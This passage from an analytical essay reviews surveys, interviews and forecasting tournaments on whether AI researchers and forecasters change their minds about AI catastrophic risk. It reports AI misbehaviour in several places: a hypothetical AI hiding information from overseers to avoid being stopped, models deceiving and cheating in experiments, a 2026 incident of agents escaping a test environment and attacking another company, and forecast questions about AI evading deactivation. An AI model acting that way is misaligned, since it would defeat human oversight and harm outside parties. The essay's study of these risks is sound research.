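| 7. Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| 8. Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
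| 9. Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The averages in the safety researchers' column apparently come from seven people, since each is a multiple of one-seventh. Most of these researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that Field was on when he did the survey.

After the reading, participants were slightly less likely to call the risks overstated and slightly more likely to say that researchers should be concerned, but Field couldn't distinguish these shifts from chance. Aschenbrenner's scenario did no better than the WIRED article. Participants found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing of the four, but as in the AI Impacts poll of the public, liking an argument wasn't clearly linked to changing one's mind.

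Some participants also said what they found implausible. One wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another complained that the writers "extrapolate naively from a graph/set of datapoints", and said anyone who could predict the future that way would be rich. Field doesn't say which passage each complaint was about, but the complaints about extrapolation fit Aschenbrenner best, because he argues from trends in computing power. A vivid scenario can help readers picture a conclusion they already have reason to accept, but these readers were still looking for a reason, and the vividness seems to have made them more suspicious.

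### What the null result can show

Of the 111 participants, 87 reached the questions after the reading, so about 22 people read each passage. Answers to the statement that the risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19. If a person's answers before and after the reading correlate at 0.8, which is only a guess, the changes have a standard deviation of about 0.75. Field would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two passages only if it was at least

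2.8 × 0.75 × √(2/22) ≈ 0.6 points.

Field's trial is good evidence against a large effect but hardly any evidence against a small one. If Russell's passage had moved people a whole point further than the WIRED article did, Field would almost certainly have noticed, but that would be a big change for a few minutes of reading. The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments moved readers by only about 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Field would have missed an effect of that size about three times in four, and would have needed around 110 readers per passage to detect it reliably.

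Field suggests that participants changed their views so little because they hold robust worldviews and may have been defensive. That is possible, but small groups and a short text would produce the same result even if no one was defensive. Also, 24 people left before the last part of the survey. If they left because the passage irritated them, those who stayed were more receptive than AI researchers in general.

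Even a clear difference between the passages wouldn't have shown that vividness mattered, because the four texts also have different authors, subjects and styles, and Joy wrote his more than twenty years before ChatGPT. Field also had no version of any passage with its comparisons removed, so he didn't test the effect of analogy.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field's main finding is that people's beliefs about AI tended to cluster into two perspectives, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent." People with the first perspective expected future AIs to be tools without goals, and tended to think that the risks are overstated and that a misbehaving AI can simply be turned off. They also wanted AGI sooner and knew less about safety research. People with the second perspective expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, thought that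 technical researchers should be concerned, and saw future AI as more like a species than a piece of software.

These perspectives closely resemble LeCun's turbojet and Russell's gorillas. A researcher who already holds the tool view will probably find the turbojet comparison natural and the gorilla comparison silly. If so, a speaker who uses a comparison from the other perspective is asking the listener to accept the disputed point before hearing any argument for it.

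Field describes two distinct worldviews, but his evidence is a set of correlations, which don't show that people fall into two groups. Height and weight are correlated too, but people don't divide into the tall and heavy and the short and light. His figures also show a good deal of overlap. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they think the risk is real but other people exaggerate it.

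The groups also disagreed less about AI's drives than their labels suggest. Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the others to expect self-preservation to emerge, but they disagreed far more strongly than the others did with the claim that people can always turn an AI off. There were only seven safety researchers, so this is weak evidence at best. Still, it suggests asking a sceptical engineer why she thinks the off switch would keep working, instead of trying to convince her that AI resembles a living thing.

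### Whether ignorance explains low concern

Many of Field's participants didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. For instance, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the technical name for the idea behind Hinton's argument about sub-goals. (The abstract of Field's paper gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, but that is the share who knew it fairly well or well.)

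The people who knew these terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises, and recommends that AI safety communicators start by explaining the concepts.

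But researchers who already worry about AI may be more likely to learn the concepts. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers are worried about AI before they have read anything. Half of them look up the safety literature, and so do a tenth of the other 80. Ten worried and eight unworried researchers now know the terms, so 56% of those who know them are worried, compared with 12% of those who don't. A survey would show a strong link between knowing the terms and being worried, even though the literature changed nobody's mind. Safety researchers could also produce this link, because they have to know the terms and presumably chose the work because they were concerned.

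Conversely, a sceptic could use the same reasoning to say that worry comes from not understanding the technology, because Field found that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with technical ideas from machine learning. Many AI researchers say something like this about other people. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers how far concerns about future AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

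Other results from that survey count against Field's explanation. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of existential catastrophe as everyone else, 5%. A median can miss differences when so many people answer with round numbers, and having thought about a subject isn't the same as knowing its terms. Still, if ignorance were the main reason for low concern, the people who had thought least should have given noticeably lower answers.

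To find out whether the concepts persuade people, someone would have to teach the concepts to a random half of a group of researchers and later compare the two halves' opinions. Field's trial is the closest to this so far, but his passages took less than five minutes to read and didn't teach the concepts he had asked about.

### Interviews before ChatGPT

Field based his nine statements on interviews about the future of AI that Vael Gates, then at Stanford University, held with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another large conference, and found the other five through recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes 40- to 60-minute Zoom conversations with people who were recruited by unsolicited email and paid to take part. Field later used Claude, Anthropic's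 language model, to pick out the main objections from 42 of the interviews, and turned the most common ones into statements.

The interviewees heard the argument for AI risk as a story about an AI chief executive. Someone tells it to make as much profit as possible without exploiting people or causing bad side effects. Nobody knows how to write those wishes down precisely enough for a machine to optimise them, so the AI may pursue something slightly different. Gates then asked what the interviewee thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. In the next part of the story, the AI needs people's approval for its plans, which they give after reading a one-page memo. It notices that they sometimes stop its plans, so it does better by leaving some things out. Hinton later made the same argument about sub-goals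 without the story.

Researchers disagreed about both parts. Many expected developers to solve such problems in the normal course of their work, or to catch them in testing. Others pointed out that people also fail to do what they are told, and societies cope. Researchers often replied to the memo story by saying that nobody would design an AI's objective so badly, or that people would oversee the AI. Some thought AGI was too far away for the question to matter.

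Researchers gave these reactions to a hypothetical machine in 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and might well answer differently now. Language models have since deceived and cheated in experiments, which makes the chief executive's memo less far-fetched. An incident in July 2026 also challenged the expectation that testing will catch the problem. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes how OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Developers did detect the attack and can improve their tests, so the incident doesn't refute the researchers who trusted testing, but it shows that a test can itself be dangerous.

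Five or six months after the interviews, 51% of participants said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This gives some support to the idea that a long conversation does more than a short text, but there was no comparison group, and people are poor judges of what has influenced them. The result also doesn't show that anyone's credence in a catastrophe rose, since someone who had never thought about the subject and dismissed it after an hour's discussion could truthfully report a lasting effect.

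### Technical and philosophical readings

Gates and Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, also ran a small study of what AI researchers like to read about AI risk. They asked 28 conference authors to rate how much they liked, agreed with and learned from eight pieces of introductory material. The researchers preferred technical material written by and for machine-learning researchers to more philosophical pieces. Their favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, about how systems change qualitatively as they grow. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard, the source of the analogy about an eight-year-old child that Wilson tested, ranked near the bottom.

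This is the best evidence so far that AI researchers dislike an analogy, but it is weak. The sample was only 28 people, and Cotra's essay is longer and more speculative than some of the others, so the analogy may not be what readers disliked. Gates and Burns measured which pieces people preferred to read, so the least popular one could still have changed the most minds. A piece's ranking also depends on the other pieces in the study. Russell's 2014 piece came in the middle of their list, but Field's participants liked it best of the four passages they read.

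Steinhardt offers a plausible explanation for why engineers react this way. In a passage that Field quotes, he contrasts an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a philosophical one, which reasons about the limit of very advanced systems and accepts thought experiments. An engineer may reject the chief executive story because no such machine exists, but still take seriously an experiment in which a real model learned to cheat. If Steinhardt is right, arguments that start from what trained models have done should persuade engineers better than stories or animal analogies, but nobody has tested this directly.

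### What probabilities researchers give

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. These surveys record the views of a much larger group of experts, but they don't measure persuasion, because the same people don't answer before and after hearing an argument. The October 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, about 15% of the researchers invited. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

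When Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", 1,321 people answered. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. For example, the answers 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 60% have a median of 5% and a mean of 16%.

To test how much the wording mattered, the team gave other randomly chosen researchers slightly different questions. Everyone also received a more general question about good and bad outcomes.

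| What the question asked about | People | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, if machines surpass people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Yet the median answer was higher among researchers who read about loss of control. Psychologists have often found that people rate a specific story as more likely than the broader event that includes it, perhaps because a named cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. If that happened here, mentioning a mechanism was enough to raise experts' answers. But the effect is much smaller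 than the doubled median makes it look, because the median jumps from one common answer to the next, as in the Harvard survey. The difference between 47% and 51% could be chance.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that many of the survey's questions are written from the point of view of people who fear AI, and that some require respondents to assume machines will surpass people at every task. He is right that not every researcher accepts this assumption. But of the questions in the table, the one that includes the assumption produced the lowest share of worried answers, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the results.

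Asking researchers what worries them most about AI gives a very different impression. In a survey reported by Ananya Karanam of University College London, only 3% chose existential risk, while misuse and misinformation came up much more often. The two results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still spend more time worrying about harms that are already happening.

Researchers can accept an argument about AI risk without changing their priorities. When the AI Impacts team gave researchers a summary of Russell's argument about badly specified objectives, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But the researchers didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

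AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the general question about catastrophe had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Although the median doubled, opinion shifted only a little. With the three wordings combined, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, compared with about 47% in 2023. The researchers also still disagreed widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

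Only a tenth of the people invited replied in 2024, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The answers also predate the events of 2025 and 2026, so they may not describe what researchers think today.

The warnings don't easily explain the rise, because researchers' estimates of the risk fell the year before, even as the warnings grew. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, ChatGPT appeared, Hinton and Bengio began to warn in public, and many people signed two letters about the dangers. In that time, researchers moved their estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task from 2060 to 2047. Yet their mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, but respondents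 from the old and new ones had similar opinions. Researchers seem to have concluded that AI was advancing much faster than they had thought, but not that it was more dangerous.

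## Eight weeks of debate between forecasters and AI risk experts

Field's participants read for less than five minutes, and Gates's interviewees talked for an hour at most. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has run two much longer tests of whether arguments change expert opinion on AI risk. The first, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. (A 2025 post by the institute gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.) Participants made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and the organisers encouraged them to write explanations that would improve other people's forecasts.

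The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

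Critics blamed the way the tournament worked. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other topics wasn't enough to absorb them. One participant hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise, and another said his team talked less over time. If the critics were right, the tournament hardly tested the arguments.

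### Choosing people who disagreed

The institute tried to address these criticisms with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it at length, and its subtitle mentions the "potential and pitfalls" of the method. The subtitle of the peer-reviewed account, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025), mentions only the method's "limits".

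The researchers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The team began looking for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on AI safety and also paid for this study. They were therefore chosen mostly by reputation, although several had good forecasting records, which were the main qualification for most of the sceptics.

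The sceptics had already spent four months in a tournament that encouraged others to persuade them, and they still put the risk below 1%. Anyone who had raised their estimate above that in response to the usual arguments was no longer eligible. The study therefore shows more about how people with firm views respond to argument than about how undecided people would.

The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, on why this century may be the most important in history. Most of them also questioned outside experts in three one-hour sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The participants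 also argued on a private forum.

The study defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This definition is narrower than the one in most surveys, because it excludes a future in which AI permanently rules over billions of people.

### How far they moved

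| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Five sceptics raised their forecasts because of something they had learned or reconsidered, and four lowered them, so the median rose while the mean fell. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs, which at first looks like persuasion.

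But three of those six said they had lowered their forecasts because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously. GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, two weeks before the project began. A fourth person had moved some probability to futures in which AI takes over but people survive, and a fifth gave no reason. The sixth had checked the part of the species comparison about humans and animals, and became less worried after learning more about how often other species died out after humans arose.

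The study had no comparison group of similar people who followed the news for eight weeks without debating. The effect of the debate could therefore be smaller than the five-point fall in the concerned group's median, or larger if the news raised some people's estimates.

### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first, suggested by critics, was that the two sides hadn't understood each other. At the end, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. The concerned participants listed nearly the same points for the sceptics' side. The sceptics also correctly identified the concerned participants' arguments, naming rapid progress, the difficulty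 of alignment, commercial pressure to hurry, and the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find power useful.

There was one notable omission. The concerned group also argued that survival requires many things to go right, and a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that no such argument appeared in the sceptics' version. Its absence could matter a great deal. Suppose extinction requires six things to go wrong, each with a 32% chance given the ones before it. The total chance is then

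0.32⁶ ≈ 0.1%,

which is the sceptics' starting median. Now suppose that survival requires six things to go right, each with a 95% chance. The chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%,

which is close to the concerned group's. Someone can get either answer from modest-looking numbers, depending on which outcome they treat as the one that needs a long run of luck.

The researchers call their findings moderate evidence against the first explanation. Some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them, and a person can summarise an argument without seeing why others find it persuasive. But these sceptics knew the concepts that many of Field's participants had never heard of, and their median was still 0.12%. Explaining AI safety vocabulary therefore seems less likely to change sceptical researchers' minds on its own.

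### How to score a crux

The second explanation was that the two groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they could agree on what to watch for and wait. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the team turned the most promising into precise questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

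Those answers, together with the person's present credence, fix a third number. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would put the risk at 28% if they did. If *x* is what she should believe if they don't, then

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × *x* = 20%,

so *x* is about 15.7%. The team scored a crux by how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would remove on average. They measured uncertainty with a formula from information theory,

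H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and greatest at 50%. Alice's uncertainty would fall by about 2% on average, and this was enough to match some of the best cruxes for the concerned group. A crystal ball that showed whether the catastrophe would happen would score 100%. When the researchers took each person's own best question, the median score was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

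The team compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, 121 pairs in all, to find out what would reduce their disagreement. The best crux was whether ARC Evals or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The researchers work through the case of a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom they call Blake and Yael.

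| | Blake | Yael | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that evaluators find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The researchers combined the two forecasts in the last row into one of 22.17%, by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap once the answer is known is then

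0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

about one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. Their figure is slightly larger because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then converted the result back into points.

The reduction is small partly because of the rules of probability. By Yael's own numbers, her credence after learning the outcome should average 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9, which is her credence now. The same holds for anyone whose probabilities are consistent, because someone who expected evidence to lower their credence on average should lower it today. The gap shrinks only because the combined forecast assigns the finding a lower probability than Yael does, and so gives more weight to the outcome that would reassure her. Blake's credence hardly changes either way. A crux like this one can close a large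 gap only if the two people disagree strongly about whether the event will happen and at least one of them would change their credence a lot because of it.

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it above 1%. So the low scores don't show that anyone had a closed mind. The team also didn't ask how people would respond to several surprising events at once, which might move them much further than any single one.

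The table gives the median answers to the question about evaluators and a few others. The median estimates of the risk before considering any of these events were 25% and 0.1%. Not everyone answered every question, so small differences from those figures mean little.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned / sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned / sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
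| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.2% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives at least 5% for extinction | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| Four peer-reviewed studies show AI models adopting sub-goals such as self-preservation | 65% / 14% | 21% / 0.15% |
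| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% |

Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic wouldn't change their forecast at all if well-known alignment researchers became much less worried. One sceptic wasn't sure a change in these researchers' views should affect his, because they seemed to think very differently and their arguments hadn't convinced him so far. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of important new information than that they would defer to their own side.

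### Agreement over a thousand years

The evidence was stronger for the third explanation, that the groups expected different things in the more distant future. The researchers asked about a broad set of bad outcomes that AI might cause, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned, median | Sceptics, median |
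|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each row has its own median. Over the whole period, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the sceptics gave 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) presents this partial agreement as its main point. But the agreement depends on combining very different outcomes. The concerned group's median for AI intentionally causing human extinction by 2100 was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% compared with 2%, of a large fall in well-being by 2100 because people misused AI.

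The groups barely disagreed about how capable AI would become. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450, with three sceptics saying it would never happen. In later interviews and written explanations, sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to use the most powerful systems widely. These reasons resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption will be slow.

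Some sceptics were still worried about the risk. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying warranted the same policies as a 25% chance. Persuading such a person to raise her estimate might not change which policies she would vote for.

### Large mammals and slow change

The fourth explanation was that the groups disagreed about more than AI. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely.

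The second-species argument influenced the number these participants began with, so it did more than illustrate their view. The researchers inferred this from what people wrote and said. They didn't test what the concerned group would have believed without the comparison, so someone might have become worried for other reasons and then found the comparison fitting.

Both starting points leave out cases that don't fit them. Most of the large mammals in Australia and the Americas disappeared after people arrived, though a changing climate may have contributed. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, kept far more of them, and most small species survived everywhere. The extinction rate therefore depends on which species are counted, and nobody knows whether humans would fare more like the large animals or the small ones. The sceptics' precedent would have led someone in 1750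 to expect the economy to keep growing as slowly as it always had, and so to fail to predict the Industrial Revolution.

The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for predicting the future. One commenter on the institute's summary thought the positions themselves might explain this difference, because people who expect the future to resemble the past can point to the historical record, while people who expect a break with it need a longer argument to explain why. Another commenter accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them.

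### Entrenchment or reasonable distrust

One reading of both studies is that people had become entrenched, and Karger and colleagues favour this explanation for the 2022 tournament. They write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. Participants would have risked little by doing this, since a forecast for 2100 is unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, the researchers report that people who saw a high risk from AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

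This evidence is about the worried participants, so it doesn't show that the superforecasters were entrenched too. Entrenchment also isn't the only possible explanation, since someone who thinks the danger will come from systems that don't exist yet should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later.

A second reading is that the sceptics were right to distrust the arguments. In a 2013 essay, Scott Alexander called this attitude "epistemic learned helplessness". He described reading fringe theories of ancient history and finding them convincing, then finding the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that in a field where he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones, finding an argument convincing gave him almost no reason to believe it.

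A likelihood ratio expresses the same idea. Suppose a skilled advocate could make a convincing case for 90% of true claims about the far future and for 75% of false ones. Hearing a convincing case would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2, which would raise a credence of 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics' median happened to move by the same amount over the eight weeks.

But distrust of arguments is only a reason to stay close to an initial estimate, and it doesn't show that 0.1% was a sensible one. The sceptics' claim that extinction requires many unlikely steps is itself a theoretical argument about something that has never happened. Someone who distrusted all such arguments equally would have trouble defending a probability as extreme as 0.1%.

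The commenter who criticised long arguments also thought the sceptics' resistance was informative because of their record. If an argument can't persuade people chosen for good forecasting, he wrote, it probably isn't strong enough to overcome the usual doubts about such arguments. He added that AI safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. The organisers chose these sceptics partly for having stayed below 1% in the tournament, which weakens his first point.

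When something happens, distrustful people should change their minds, while entrenched people should explain it away. Sceptics said they would respond much more to demonstrations of dangerous abilities than to theory. Their median estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, to 1%, if evaluators reported that AI could copy itself, gain resources and evade deactivation. But if four peer-reviewed studies showed AI models adopting sub-goals such as self-preservation, the median person in each group would not change their estimate. One concerned participant said this wouldn't be very difficult to demonstrate, and a sceptic said it would only mean that nobody would trust AI to act independently. People's predictions of their own reactions are also weak evidence of how they will react.

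The stalemate is not unusual. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars about 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in the social sciences. The scholars rarely gave up their original theory, though many came away with a more detailed view of when each side was right. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Minds may change even less often than the survey suggests, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project. Philip Tetlock, who led the research that identified superforecasters and has long promoted adversarial collaboration, took part in the survey and in both AI risk studies.

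Those scholars also designed experiments together and looked at the results, which the AI participants couldn't do. If psychologists seldom abandon a theory even with fresh data on their own question, it isn't surprising that 22 people who couldn't yet observe the outcomes in 2100 kept their views.

### Which forecasts came true

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. AI had advanced faster than either group expected. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

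The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology, where both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. In these examples, experts expected faster change than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on clean energy. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than simply predicting that nothing would change.

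The institute found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. Superforecasters were particularly wrong about AI, which weakens the case for trusting the sceptics because of their record, but the review doesn't give a similar reason to trust the people who predicted disaster. The review scored forecasts from 2022 and collected no new ones, so it can't show whether anyone's estimate of the risk has changed.

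In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel that is better suited to tracking changes in expert opinion. Its 339 experts come from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, and the institute planned to survey them about once a month. Surveying the same people each time makes it possible to tell whether experts have changed their minds or different experts have responded.

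Even so, a change in the panel's timelines doesn't imply a change in its estimates of the risk. In 2023, the 22 participants agreed closely on how likely powerful AI was by 2100 but disagreed enormously about extinction. They were also divided about what faster progress would mean. The researchers asked them to suppose that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, far faster than it ever has. Ten would raise their estimate of the risk, eight would lower it and four would keep it the same. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful systems, while others thought it would be a sign that dangerous ones were coming. How AI researchers' answers to AI Impacts surveys changed between 2022 and 2023 also shows that timelines and risk estimates can move separately.

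### Incidents as evidence

The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems, are much closer to what the sceptics asked for than any theoretical argument, but they don't clearly match the best crux. An escape shows that a system can get past some of its restraints, but the question about evaluators also required the system to be able to copy itself, gain resources and evade deactivation. The question about a developer who tries to disable a costly system after it seeks power may be a closer match, depending on whether judges would call the agents' behaviour power-seeking. If they did, the sceptics' median answer from 2023 implies a rise from 0.1% to only 0.2%.

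The same event can also be strong evidence for one group and weak evidence for the other. If evaluators reported that AI had all three dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, a likelihood ratio of about 10. The concerned group's median would stay at 25%, a ratio of 1. Most of that group already expected such abilities to appear at some point, and several thought that finding them early would be partly good news, because it would show that testing worked and might lead to better policies. Incidents are also mixed news, because developers who catch one show that people can still intervene.

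After an incident, almost anyone can explain why it fits what they already believed. The participants in the 2023 study made that harder for themselves by writing down in advance how much particular events would change their minds. Researchers could ask the same 22 people the original question about existential catastrophe again and compare any change in their answers with the change they predicted, to find out whether the sceptics were entrenched or reasonably cautious.

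## When a persuasive analogy is also good evidence

In the eight-week debate, the concerned participants began their argument with what happened to large mammals after humans arrived. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded Mechanize, thinks people should rely on such comparisons much less. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), he quotes ten examples from people who discuss the dangers of AI. The podcast host Rob Wiblin compares predicting advanced AI to predicting how octopuses will think before any exist, with only their ancestor, a sea snail, to study. Other writers describe an engineered virus that gets harder to contain, or programmers who cast spells without knowing what will come through the portal.

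Barnett accepts that pictures like these can help explain an idea, but he objects that listeners take them for arguments, often because speakers mean them that way. Listeners then feel they have a specific, credible model of how AI will behave, when nobody has one.

### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

Barnett also thinks people choose analogies for the image they evoke. In a conversation with Wiblin, Ajeya Cotra compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, an animal that may be charming when young but could tear its keeper's face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. Since a carefully raised chimpanzee can turn out dangerous, the same is at least possible for AI. The example doesn't establish how likely this is, and Barnett sees no reason to think an ape is a better guide to the likelihood than a dog.

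One reader replied that the dog is the more selective choice, because people have domesticated so few species. Jared Diamond's count in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) supports the reader's point: of 148 species of large plant-eating land mammals, people have domesticated 14. Barnett answered that developers select for good behaviour when they train AI systems, which is closer to breeding dogs than to adopting a chimpanzee from the wild.

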